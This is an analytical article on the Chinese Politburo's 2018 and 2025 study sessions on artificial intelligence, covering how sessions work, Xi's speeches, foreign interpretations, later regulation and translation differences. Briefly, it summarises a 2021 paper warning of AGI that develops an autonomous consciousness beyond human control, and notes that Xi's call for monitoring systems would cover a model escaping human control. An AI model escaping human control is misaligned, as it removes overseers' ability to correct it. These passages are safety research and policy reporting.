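# The Chinese Politburo's study sessions on artificial intelligence, 2018 and 2025

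## How Politburo study sessions work and what their published summaries can show

The Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior officials, leads the Chinese Communist Party between meetings of the Party's Central Committee. It normally meets once a month. Several times a year its members also hold a collective study session (集体学习), a meeting on one topic that usually consists of an expert's lecture, a discussion and a speech by the general secretary. Two of these sessions, on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025, have dealt with artificial intelligence. Xi Jinping, general secretary since 2012, spoke at both.

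After a study session, the state news agency Xinhua publishes an official summary, called a readout. The Party does not publish transcripts. Xi has said little in public about AI, so analysts have read the two AI readouts very closely, sometimes phrase by phrase. Whether such close reading is justified depends on what sort of event a study session is and how much of it the readout covers.

### From topic to speech

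Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, began the sessions within weeks of taking over the Party. The first, on 26 December 2002, was on the Constitution. The sessions had a forerunner in the law lectures that scholars gave from the 1980s in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing. Gore (2020) recounts in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* that senior officials who had suffered from the lawlessness of the Cultural Revolution pushed for those lectures. In *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*, Hart (2021) counts 151 Politburo study sessions by the end of June 2021, 77 under Hu and 74 under Xi.

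A Politburo member may propose a topic from the policy field that he or she oversees, or a Party office, commission or policy institution may submit one. Hart argues that Xi influences both the submission and the approval of topics, because he chairs many of the commissions that submit them and probably gives the final approval. The evidence does not confirm that he gives final approval, and Gore also only presumes it.

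Preparation is slow and heavily supervised. *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* (Lu, 2007) gives the fullest description, covering the Hu years. The Party's Central Policy Research Office chose the topic and passed it to the relevant ministries, which assembled a research team and picked lecturers for the Party's General Office to approve. Sometimes several teams competed to write the text, and the winners usually had three months to prepare it. Both offices then checked the lecture, and officials sat through two or three full rehearsals and corrected the speaker's volume, tone and pace. Qin Yaqing, a scholar of international relations who lectured in February 2004, recalled needing four months and several mock seminars to prepare a 45-minute lecture. There is little evidence that supervision has loosened under Xi. An anonymous 2025 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk mentions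 a professor who spent more than three months on a 2013 lecture about historical materialism.

The Party's central offices approve every word of a lecture before the lecturer delivers it. Lecturers do offer "work recommendations", but the leadership's own staff have already read and approved them.

The session usually takes place in Huairen Hall, inside Zhongnanhai, on the same day as an ordinary Politburo meeting. On 25 April 2025, for example, the members also reviewed the state of the economy, according to People's Daily Online's list of Politburo meetings, *二十届中央政治局会议*. At the study session, members sit by rank around a large oval table, with the lecturer at one end and the general secretary at the other. The format that Hu set up runs for two hours, with 80 minutes of lecture, 30 of questions and discussion, and 10 for the general secretary to sum up.

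Xi seems to speak for much longer than ten minutes. The published text of his speech at his first session, in November 2012, is almost 7,000 Chinese characters long, and that of a speech from November 2015 is 4,300. Gore estimates that, at Xi's reading speed, the first would have lasted 45 to 50 minutes and the second close to half an hour. Xi is unlikely to have improvised speeches of that length after hearing a lecture, so it is safer to read his remarks at a study session as a prepared policy statement than as a reaction to what the expert told him.

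### What the sessions are for

Lu, writing after 43 sessions, thought that informing the leaders was the smaller part of their use. The sessions also let the leadership signal its priorities to lower officials, publicise new programmes, reach consensus among its own members and project an image of studious, modern government. They helped with spotting talent too. Wan Gang, who lectured in December 2004, later became science minister. But staff of the General Office told Chinese reporters that the main value lay in getting decisions carried out, and Lu found the preparation process good evidence for this. China's leaders can summon any expert for a private talk, so they do not need several agencies, a research team and three months just to hear advice. The long preparation makes more sense if one purpose is to get the ministries working on the topic.

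Officials lower in the hierarchy then study the general secretary's speech. Hart reports that after a session on intellectual property in November 2020, the head of China's intellectual property agency led its officials in studying what Xi had said. The Center for Strategic Translation, which publishes a glossary of Party terms, says topics are chosen to signal priorities to cadres across the country as well as to educate the Politburo.

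Analysts disagree about how much real learning still takes place in the sessions. Gore believes that the sessions under Hu were closer to genuine learning and that Xi has turned them into something "akin to a political charade". As evidence, he notes that Xi cut the number of lecturers per session from two to one, invited 35 speakers who were not scholars in his first term, and regularly closes with an authoritative statement on the lecturer's subject. *High Politics in China* (2026), a review of the Politburo's 2025 meetings by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, takes the study sessions more at face value, as a way to obtain input, refine thinking and align the Party's position.

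The half-hour discussion would settle this, but outsiders know almost nothing about it. There are a few recollections of lively discussions. A session in December 2004 on the history of Chinese socialism ran past three hours, and an education official who lectured in August 2006 remembered a heated exchange about rural schools. Both stories date from Hu's time, so they show that the format allows a real discussion but not that Xi's Politburo has them.

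### Checking the usual description

English-language accounts tend to repeat the claims that under Xi a session takes place "roughly every six weeks" and that the Politburo "always invites" one or more experts from academia or think tanks. Both claims appear in a translator's note to the 2025 AI readout, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

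People's Daily Online's table *二十届中央政治局集体学习* lists the dates, topics and speakers of the current Politburo's sessions, from the 1st on 25 October 2022 to the 25th on 28 April 2026. The average gap is about 53 days (1,281 days over 24 intervals), or seven and a half weeks, and individual gaps range from three weeks to three months. The six-week figure is out of date. It matches Xi's first term, for which the dates in Gore's appendix give an average of 42 days, but the average rose to about 47 days in the first three years of his second term. Because sessions are now less frequent, being chosen as a topic is more significant. There were only five sessions in 2025, and one of them was on AI.

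Four of the 24 sessions in the table (the 1st, 2nd, 4th and 11th) had no outside lecturer, and Politburo members spoke about their own work or their study of Party doctrine. At three others, the lecturers were serving officials from the Party's personnel department, the military's Joint Staff Department and the anti-corruption commission. Both AI sessions followed the usual format of a lecture by a professor, with Gao Wen speaking in 2018 and Zheng Nanning in 2025.

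Four of the 24 sessions concerned technology, on a fairly generous reading: basic research (February 2023), new energy technology (February 2024), AI (April 2025) and the industries of the future (January 2026). Counting the November 2025 session on governing online content would make five. The AI session is the only one about a single digital technology.

The 2018 AI session was the third in a run of five on particular technologies, held roughly once a year under Xi, so it does not by itself show that the leadership had singled AI out. Under Hu, technology sessions were few and broad, although one in January 2007 covered the internet and how to manage its culture. The run under Xi began on 9 October 2016 with a session on how to build China into a strong power in cyberspace. The lecturer was Wei Shaojun, who ran the microelectronics institute at Tsinghua University, and the choice of a chip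 specialist for a session on networks suggests that the leaders were already thinking about hardware. On 8 December 2017 the computer scientist Mei Hong lectured on the national big data strategy. Sessions followed on AI in October 2018, blockchain (the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies) on 24 October 2019 and quantum technology in October 2020.

### What a readout leaves out

The readout of the 2025 session has eight paragraphs in CSET's translation. One two-sentence paragraph covers everything that happened before Xi spoke: Zheng lectured and made suggestions, and the Politburo's members listened studiously and held a discussion. The readout omits what he suggested and what anyone asked. The sentence about listening is boilerplate that appears almost word for word for all 20 sessions in the People's Daily table that had a lecturer, so Xinhua would presumably have printed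 it even if members had disagreed sharply about AI regulation.

The rest paraphrases Xi's speech. Many paragraphs open with "Xi Jinping stressed" or "Xi Jinping pointed out" and use no quotation marks, so readers cannot tell his own words from an editor's summary. The Party sometimes publishes the full text, at a time it chooses. His November 2015 speech on Marxist political economy, for example, came out in August 2020.

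A phrase appears in a readout because the Party wanted officials to see it, so readers can safely treat it as the official line on that date. If a subject is missing, Xi may never have raised it, or he may have discussed it at length and Xinhua's editors cut it. Arguments that rely on Xi not mentioning something are therefore much weaker than arguments from what he did say, and the literature on the AI sessions contains many of both.

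The Chinese readout of a study session is itself a summary, and the official English reports can leave out even more. When the Stanford project DigiChina translated the 2018 readout as *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), its editors noted that official media had supplied considerably less detail in English than in Chinese, and that this happens often.

Some sessions have no published readout. The People's Daily table jumps from the 12th session, in February 2024, to the 14th, in May. The list of translated readouts kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, goes from the 25th to the 27th, which took place on 30 July 2026. The Epoch Times (大纪元), in *中共政治局第26次集体学习秘而不宣* (2026), counts the 13th and 26th as the only sessions of the current Politburo that official media never reported. The newspaper is fiercely hostile to the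 Party, but the gaps in the Party's own numbering support its count. Since the leaders can keep a session quiet, they chose to let the public know that they had studied AI.

### Whether sessions predict policy

People who follow China's technology policy would like to treat a Politburo study session as an early sign that new rules or funding on the same subject will follow some months later. Two cases are cited as evidence of this pattern.

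The first example is blockchain. In June 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued "guiding opinions" on the technology that cited Xi's speech at the October 2019 session. This is solid evidence that officials treat such a speech as an authority to act on. The session is less useful as a forecast of policy, because the document took twenty months to appear and the citation does not show that the ministry would have acted differently if the Politburo had studied another subject.

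The second case is the session of 24 July 2023 on "military governance", which was followed by a wave of purges in the armed forces, including the removal of nine generals that December. ChinaTalk offers this as an example of a session that signalled action to come. It may have been, but the Politburo very often studies a military subject in late July, just before the army's anniversary on 1 August. It did so every year from 2016 to 2020, and again in 2024 and 2026. A military session in July 2023 was therefore close to routine and gave no sign of the purges. Only the choice of "governance" as its theme could have been a warning, and that is much easier to see in hindsight.

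After the education lecture of August 2006, the government raised subsidies for poor rural students and introduced tuition waivers at some teacher-training universities. The lecturer believed that he had made a difference, and he was well placed to know, but he was not a neutral judge.

However, the policy often comes before the session. Xi announced his "comprehensive national security concept" in April 2014, and the Politburo studied the subject ten days later. Hu's main programmes, such as the "harmonious society", became session topics in the same way. The State Council also issued its national AI plan the year before the 2018 AI session. Despite the military example, ChinaTalk's author concludes that sessions typically "solidify and broadcast" a view the leader already holds. Lu reached much the same judgement in 2007, adding that any effect the sessions have is indirect and hard to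 measure.

This second view is better supported, partly because it also explains the blockchain case, since a ministry writing rules later would naturally quote a speech that fixed the official line. It also fits the months of vetting, which would be unusual if the sessions were meant to try out new ideas. CSIS seems to have become more careful on the same question. In its standard introduction to the readouts, it used to call the sessions "important signals" of what the leadership cares about. In its entries for sessions from February 2025 onwards, it writes that they "can signal" this, though the change may only reflect an editor's preference.

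Lu, Gore, Hart and ChinaTalk all argue from selected cases. Nobody in this debate has taken all the sessions since 2002, including the many obscure ones, and compared how often new policy followed them with how often it appeared on subjects the Politburo never studied. That comparison is needed because China issues policy documents on nearly everything, so it is easy to find one that came out a year or two after a given session.

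## The October 2018 session and Chinese AI policy up to 2024

When the Politburo studied AI on 31 October 2018, China already had a national strategy for it. The State Council, China's cabinet, had released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan) on 20 July 2017. Xi's speech at the session follows that plan closely, in places almost word for word, so it is hard to tell which later policies the speech influenced.

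### The 2017 AI plan

The State Council set targets for three dates, given here from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| Date | Standing of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations, in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
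| 2030 | World-leading throughout, and the main global centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws and ethical norms |

The 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan acknowledged that China trailed the developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that it had far too few top researchers. It predicted that AI would disrupt employment, privacy and international relations, and called for its development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". Xi used the same phrase in his 2018 speech, and Chinese writers have since quoted it from there.

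In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology announced two bodies to help carry out the plan, an office with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions and a Strategic Advisory Committee of 27 people. Most of the committee's members were academics and five came from companies, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. The members included Mei Hong, who lectured the Politburo on big data in December 2017, and both of the Politburo's AI lecturers, Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning.

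### The trade conflict and two lectures

By the autumn of 2018 China and the United States had spent months raising tariffs on each other. In April the US government had also banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, which nearly collapsed before the government lifted the ban in July. On the day of the AI session the Politburo met separately on the economy and acknowledged growing "downward pressure", as Gitter, Bowie and Callan (2018) recorded in their *Weekly Report* on Party affairs. The next day Xi spoke to Donald Trump by telephone about trade.

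A few days before the session, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, heard a lecture on AI from Tan Tieniu, a computer vision researcher and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. DigiChina published the full text in English as Tan (2018), *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. Tan told the legislators that the ZTE ban had proved the need for "independent, controllable" technology. China published more AI papers than any other country, he said, but ranked only 34th in their citation impact. He counted 1,325 high-quality papers at the research frontier from the United States and 248 from China. He also said that Chinese AI law was lagging and might seriously constrain the industry. He called human-level machine intelligence the "grand ultimate goal" of the field but said research on it was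 at a very early stage. His list of popular misconceptions included the idea that robots will rule the world within 30 years.

Gao Wen, who addressed the Politburo, is a professor at Peking University and the founding director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-funded AI institute in Shenzhen. The US Commerce Department has since added the laboratory to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations, according to The Wire China. The Party has not published Gao's lecture. Tan's text is a poor substitute because Tan was addressing a different body, and Party offices would have approved Gao's wording separately.

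A later paper has attracted attention as a clue to Gao's views. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) warn that humanity may face major security risks once AI reaches general intelligence, meaning ability across the whole range of human tasks. They trace the danger to uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the possibility of an autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. They propose assessing such systems by their abilities, motives and behaviour. They say developers should make models interpretable and strictly constrain their basic values during research, then select a system's motives and give it human values before use.

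Gao is the last of the paper's seven authors. ChinaTalk cites the paper as evidence that Xi's chosen experts take AI risk seriously. That is a fair description of Gao in 2021, but the paper is weak evidence about the lecture because it appeared more than two years later and came out of a Chinese Academy of Engineering project with a 2019 project number.

### What Xi said

Xi began with international competition. In DigiChina's translation of the readout, he called AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, meaning that it pulls other technologies and industries along. Developing it was "an important strategic handhold" by which China could "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition". The Chinese word, 抓手, is officials' jargon for a means of getting a larger task moving. Other translators have chosen "tool", "lever" and "starting point".

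Xi's remarks draw on the 2017 AI plan most clearly in this opening. He attributed the rise of AI to mobile internet, big data, supercomputing, sensor networks and brain science, the same five examples the plan gives, in the same order. His list of AI's new characteristics, from deep learning to autonomous operation, also matches the plan item for item.

He then said that China should support scientists working in the "no man's land" at the frontier of research, be "in the front ranks" of AI theory and take the lead in core technologies. It had to identify its own weak points and ensure that these technologies were "firmly grasped in our own hands". The reason was clear after ZTE, and in May Xi had told a meeting of China's scientific and engineering academies much the same about core technologies in general. He named China's huge quantities of data and the size of its market as its strengths.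 He also said that demand and the market should guide development, and called for more training of AI specialists.

Xi then turned to the economy. China was moving from high-speed growth to what the Party calls "high-quality development", and he wanted AI to raise productivity in agriculture, manufacturing and services. He asked for AI companies strong enough to help others develop and for infrastructure suited to a "smart society".

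Xi then turned to daily life and government. He wanted AI in schools, health care, housing, transport and the care of elderly and disabled people. He also called for AI systems for government services and decision-making, better prediction of what the public needs, smart cities, and the "deep application of AI in the field of public security". The last item is a single clause with no detail, but it shows that the leadership approved of AI in policing at a time when police in Xinjiang were already using facial recognition and large databases against the region's Uyghurs.

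Two sentences near the end, about 75 of the translation's roughly 1,000 words, deal with risk. Xi said officials should analyse and prevent potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable". He said they should also support research on legal, ethical and social questions and establish laws, institutions and ethical principles. Xinhua's summary gives no example of a risk. It is also unclear from the wording whether Xi was thinking of accidents, crime, unrest or foreign attack, because 安全, the word translated as "secure", covers both safety and security. DigiChina's translators rendered it as "safe" in the plan and "secure" in the speech. Finally, Xi told leading officials at every level to study the technology and increase policy support for it.

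### How foreign readers took it

The phrase "healthy development" in DigiChina's headline comes from Xinhua's headline. "Healthy" here means something like orderly growth under state guidance, with safety as one part of it. Near the top of the readout, the phrase appears with strong leadership, good planning and integration with the economy, and Xi connects it to law and ethics only at the end. An English reader could easily misread the headline as a sign that Xi's main concern was safety.

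Most other readers saw the session as part of a race. On the day it took place, Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, described AI as what the Party "clearly sees as the primary future technology battleground", with "massive economic, social and military advantages" for the winner (Bishop (2018), *Politburo signals more support for economy; Politburo study session on AI*). His references to the high ground and self-reliance match the readout, which does not mention military advantages, although Xi did mention national security. Bishop may well be right about what the leaders believed, but the better evidence is the 2017 plan, which openly calls for AI in national defence. The South China Morning Post's *Develop and control* found a continued ambition for "technological dominance", which is stronger than anything in the readout, where Xi speaks of the initiative and the front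 ranks. China Daily, the government's own English-language newspaper, chose a milder theme for its headline, *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (Cao (2018)).

CCAS's *CHINA-INTERNAL*, a note from an Indian think tank, mistakenly says Xi told the AI session that the external environment is undergoing "profound changes", and interprets this as a reference to American limits on technology sales. The phrase comes from the economic meeting held the same day. The error makes Xi appear to be answering Washington directly, which he does not do anywhere in the readout.

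*Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), Gregory Allen's report for the Center for a New American Security, also draws on the speech to argue that Xi wanted both world leadership in AI and less dependence on imports. Its two direct quotations are accurate apart from small slips, such as "critical and AI core technologies" for "critical and core technologies". But Allen introduces them by saying that Xi repeated the conclusion that China should "achieve world-leading levels", a phrase from the 2017 plan. His notes make the origin clear, but a hurried reader would attribute the phrase to Xi. Allen's evidence of Chinese fears of an AI arms race comes from other sources, including the senior legislator Fu Ying and his own conversations with diplomats and military scholars.

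The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it, also took its main evidence of Chinese ambition from the plan. Its *Interim Report* (2019) said that China had declared its intent "to become the world leader in AI by 2030". The State Council's goal was to reach world-leading levels and become the primary centre of innovation, which is similar but allows for other countries to be among the leaders.

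Johnson (2025) offers a more ambitious interpretation in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, arguing that the speech put the 2017 plan into operation and "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". He cites Xi's call for disruptive breakthroughs at the frontier and the plan's mention of general AI as a research subject. The speech's line about breakthroughs in theory, methods, tools and systems does come straight from the plan. But Xi could have wanted frontier research for many reasons besides general intelligence. Officials also used the term openly, as Tan did before the legislature that same week, so its absence from the readout is weak evidence either way about hidden ambitions. The claim that the speech put the plan into operation is also too strong, because the speech set no budgets or deadlines and named no agencies, and the office in charge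 of the plan had already existed for almost a year.

### What followed, and what it owed to the speech

In June 2019 a committee of experts under the science ministry issued eight principles for governing AI, including fairness, privacy, shared responsibility and "agile governance". The preamble calls for "healthy development" and for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. This wording echoes the 2017 plan as much as Xi's speech, since the plan contains the same formula and speaks of "healthy and sustainable development". The plan had also asked for the first ethical norms by 2020. When the same committee published more detailed ethics norms in September 2021, the opening lines cited the 2017 plan and the 2019 principles as the basis for them.

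The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the state think tank CAICT and the research arm of the online retailer JD, quotes Xi directly. Its preface reproduces his sentence on risk in full to introduce a discussion of stable, explainable and fair AI. The white paper also recommends caution in research on artificial general intelligence. Its recommendations are not binding, but it shows how useful two sentences from a general secretary can be to people who already want to work on a subject.

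The binding rules have a much weaker connection to the 2018 session. From March 2022 regulators required companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations and to register influential algorithms with the state. Rules on synthetic images, audio and video took effect in January 2023. Rules on generative AI followed in August 2023 and made providers responsible for the legality of their training data and the political acceptability of their output. The regulators based all of these on statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law, as is normal for Chinese regulations, so the lack of any reference to Xi's speech means little. Stronger evidence is that the agencies were responding to recommendation feeds, deepfakes and, after November 2022, ChatGPT, which are kinds of product Xi had not mentioned in 2018. The rules fit both his general call for laws and the plan's 2025 deadline for them,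 and there is no public evidence to distinguish the influence of one from that of the other.

One good argument for giving the speech more credit is that a Politburo session would have strengthened officials' political incentive to support AI at every level of government, an effect that can't be measured by counting citations. But officials already had this incentive by February 2018, eight months before Gao's lecture, when Triolo and Goodrich (2018) observed that Xi's personal interest made AI politically as well as economically important to them.

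Xi's own later statements on AI are mostly brief. His report to the Party Congress in October 2022 named AI as one of seven "new growth engines", along with biotechnology and new energy. Yang Xiujun (2024), a professor of Marxism at Shanghai University, quotes that line in an article that sorts Xi's remarks on AI under the headings of strategic opportunity, technological empowerment, ethical norms and people's livelihood, with no separate heading for risk.

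Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative went well beyond the 2018 speech. It repeats the old formula and adds fairness, and it also calls for testing AI systems and grading them by risk, keeping AI under human control at all times, and giving all countries an equal say in setting the rules. In September 2024 the national standards committee TC260 presented its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* as a way of carrying out the initiative. The framework matches types of risk with technical and managerial measures. By then, officials writing about governance had a newer and more detailed statement by Xi to work from than the 2018 speech.

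In June 2024 Xi wrote to Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University who has campaigned for international cooperation on AI safety. ChinaTalk cites the letter as one sign that Xi listens to scientists concerned about safety. In the published text, however, Xi praises Yao's teaching and asks him to keep training innovative scientists, so the letter is evidence that Xi respects Yao, but not that he agrees with him about AI.

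The Third Plenum, the Central Committee meeting of July 2024, matters more. Its decision told the government to establish an oversight system to ensure AI safety (建立人工智能安全监管制度). This was more specific than Xi's general call in 2018 for research, laws and ethical principles, though the instruction is one clause in a passage on public security and does not mention the 2018 session. A ChinaTalk article judged the following spring that the order had produced nothing substantial.

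The 2018 speech is still used, mainly for its opening lines on competition. In February 2025, Gao quoted the "lead goose" passage in a People's Daily article, *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, then repeated the "strategic handhold" sentence without quotation marks, as part of his own argument. On 14 July 2026, People's Daily Online carried a state television report on the growth of China's AI industry, with a summary that began with the same sentence.

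## The April 2025 session: its setting, its text and its translation

The Politburo studied AI again on the afternoon of Friday, 25 April 2025, six and a half years after Gao Wen's lecture. Xi repeated much of what he had said in 2018, but he was more specific about hardware, policy tools and risk. The English translations of his speech disagree in several important places, so people who rely on them can miss some of the changes and see others that aren't there.

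### The months before the session

In December 2024 and January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American systems and, according to the company, cost far less. On 17 February Xi met private entrepreneurs in Beijing, including DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and Jack Ma of Alibaba.

Pressure from Washington was growing at the same time. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in mid-April Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip it had designed to comply with the earlier rules. In January the outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers to decide how much AI computing power each could import. Companies were to comply from 15 May, but the Trump administration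 dropped the rule days before. Also in April, the United States and China each raised tariffs on the other's goods above 100 per cent.

ChinaTalk calls DeepSeek the "obvious" reason for the session, since a few months of preparation starting in January would end in April. That fits the three months lecturers have usually had to prepare. With that much lead time, the tariffs and the H20 decision probably came too late to explain the choice of topic, although they could have influenced the wording of Xi's speech. But the Party has not revealed when it chose the topic, and it had other reasons to return to AI after the Third Plenum's order on AI safety the previous July.

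### Zheng Nanning

The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University and was its president from 2003 to 2014. He specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, notes that he has rarely discussed large models in public. He earned his doctorate at Keio University in Japan, served as a chief scientist in the state's 863 Program for strategic technologies, and led the creation of one of China's first experimental undergraduate degrees in AI. He has been a delegate to three Party congresses.

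In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the session, Helen Toner of Georgetown University thought that the choice of an "old-school" researcher reinforced the impression that the Politburo had no special interest in generative AI and language models. The inference is weak because Party offices control the text of a lecture, which makes the lecturer's own specialism poor evidence of what the members heard. AI Safety in China reports that four days after the session, Xi visited a Shanghai start-up incubator with a strong focus on large models.

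ChinaTalk draws a more hopeful conclusion, comparing Xi's "hand-chosen" experts to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who warn that AI could be catastrophic, rather than to Yann LeCun, who doubts it. The evidence for Zheng is that he has called AI a double-edged sword and asked for help from philosophy, law and the humanities in dealing with its risks, but many scientists who are not especially worried would say the same. Since at least 2016, Zheng has also listed giving machines "self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect" among the three great challenges for his field. Many safety researchers would regard that as a danger rather than a goal. There is also no public evidence that Xi picked Zheng personally.

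Zheng's selection does show that the Party's offices trusted him to deliver the approved message. His own views would have made this easy. In 2016 he was already urging China to pursue basic research and applications together, and both are goals in the readout.

### The readout, paragraph by paragraph

The official topic in 2025 was how to strengthen AI's "development and regulation" (发展和监管), whereas in 2018 it had been the current state and trends of AI. The first paragraph of the readout summarises Xi's message that China should use the new whole-nation system, rely on itself, orient its work towards applications, and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction". The new whole-nation system (新型举国体制) is the Party's term for concentrating state and market resources on strategic technologies. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, explains in DigiChina that it combines strong government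 support with an acceptance that the market is better at producing breakthroughs.

The summary of Xi's speech follows a short paragraph on Zheng's lecture. Xi first credited the Party's planning with an "overall, systematic leap" in China's AI capabilities, in Sinocism's translation, then admitted that China still had shortcomings in basic theory and key core technologies. The 2017 plan had included a similar admission, but its repetition only three months after DeepSeek released R1 suggests that the leadership still did not believe China had caught up. Xi also wanted China to hold the initiative in AI "development and governance". In 2018 he had spoken of the initiative in global science and technology competition, without mentioning governance.

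In the fourth paragraph, on technology, Xi called for breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools, much as he did in 2018. He told officials to concentrate resources on high-end chips and foundational software (基础软件), which includes operating systems and the frameworks developers use to build models. The goal is an independent and controllable (自主可控) system of hardware and software, meaning one that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. He had not named chips in the 2018 readout, though the ZTE ban was then only months old. The paragraph ends with his call to use AI to change how scientists do research in every field.

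Xi next listed China's strengths as its data, complete industrial system, many settings for using AI and huge market. He wanted companies to lead an innovation system that connects them with universities, research institutes and users. He also called for AI to upgrade traditional industries and open up new ones, and for the state to coordinate computing infrastructure and encourage organisations to share data.

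In 2018 Xi had only told officials to increase policy support. The sixth paragraph of the 2025 readout lists the tools for this: intellectual property, public spending and taxation, government procurement, open access to facilities, and finance for technology. Xi also asked for AI education at every stage of schooling and for the general public, and for better career support and evaluation for researchers. He set no budgets, targets or deadlines and put no agency in charge.

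The seventh paragraph is entirely about risk. Xi said AI brings unprecedented opportunities and also risks that people have not faced before. He told officials to speed up work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical principles, and to build systems for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response", so that AI is safe, reliable and controllable. In 2018 he had also called for laws and ethical principles, but not for those three systems.

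The three systems were new to Xi's speeches on AI but not to Chinese policy. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI point out in DigiChina that the 2021 ethics norms and a February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan already referred to similar mechanisms. Xi gave no example of what officials should monitor. The wording would cover a model that escapes human control, but also fraud, cyberattacks or political content that the Party dislikes.

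The 2025 text gives risk its own paragraph, which can make the attention to risk look larger than it is. In CSET's translation the paragraph has 74 words, almost exactly the same number as the two sentences on risk in the 2018 translation. Because the 2025 text is shorter overall, the share devoted to risk rose from about 7 or 8 per cent to a little over 10. Xi's request for particular systems in 2025 is stronger evidence of change.

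The last paragraph is on international cooperation. Xi said AI can be an "international public good", promised to help the Global South (developing countries) build technological capacity, and called for a global governance framework "as early as possible".

### What changed between the two readouts

| Subject | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Core technology | Core technologies "in our own hands", no mention of chips | High-end chips and foundational software |
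| Applications | Guided by demand and the market | "Application-oriented", in the headline and the opening summary |
| Policing and government | Public security, smart cities, government decision-making | Absent |
| Daily life | Schools, health care, housing, transport, care of elderly and disabled people | AI education only |
| Risk | Analysis and prevention, laws, ethics | Laws and ethics, plus monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
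| "Safe, reliable and controllable" | Present | Present |
| International cooperation | Absent | A full paragraph |
| General intelligence (AGI), language models | Absent | Absent |

The entries marked "absent" are the least reliable guide to what Xi thinks, because a readout can omit a subject he has raised elsewhere. For example, the readout of the first AI session, in October 2018, does not mention international cooperation. Only weeks earlier, in September, Xi had written to the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries needed to work together on the legal, security, employment and ethical problems of AI, according to a July 2026 Xinhua article.

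The omission of policing calls for the same caution. No other evidence suggests that the leadership had turned against AI in public security, and a shorter text with more emphasis on industry had less room for a list of uses. The readout's nearest reference to language models is to the "rapid evolution" of "new-generation" AI (新一代人工智能), a label that goes back to the 2017 plan, but everyone at the session would have known which AI products had made the headlines.

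Changes in what the text includes are more informative than its omissions. "Application-oriented" (突出应用导向) is one of three phrases in the 2025 Chinese headline, so its prominence was deliberate. In 2018 Xi had also asked for AI that served economic demand, but much later in his speech.

### Where the translations disagree

There are four complete English translations of the readout. Ben Murphy translated it for CSET within two days of its publication, and DigiChina's forum directed readers to his version. The others are Bishop's in Sinocism, CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* (2025), which includes the Chinese text beside the English, and Xinhua's official version, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). Unlike in 2018, Xinhua translated the whole readout, but its English headline omits self-reliance and the focus on applications,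 which come first in the Chinese headline.

The most serious error in CSET's version is that it omits the sentence in which Xi admitted that China was still weak in basic theory and core technologies (在基础理论、关键核心技术等方面还存在短板弱项). The sentence appears in a provincial government department's repost of the Chinese readout, in the Xinhua text that CSIS reproduces, and in Xinhua's own English version. Without it, the instruction to "face disparities head-on" directly follows the praise for China's progress, and a reader can't tell that Xi meant technological gaps rather than, say, inequality.

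CSET also omitted the words "with broad consensus" (具有广泛共识) from the last sentence, where Xi calls for a global governance framework. Without them, he asks only for a framework soon, which sounds more like a plan to impose Chinese rules. CSIS translates the phrase as "globally recognized", which is closer but loses the idea that countries should agree on the framework.

Both omissions look like slips. The remaining differences are mostly matters of judgement.

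| Chinese | CSET | CSIS | Sinocism | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 赢得优势 | win superiority | gain an advantage | gain the advantage | secure a competitive edge |
| 国际公共产品 | international public good | international public good | international public good | global public good |
| 前所未有 / 前所未遇 | unprecedented / unprecedented | unprecedented / unprecedented | unprecedented / unprecedented | unprecedented / not seen before |
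| 做好科技金融文章 | do a good job of writing S&T financing documents | improve technology finance design | make good use of science and technology finance | better leverage the role of sci-tech financing |
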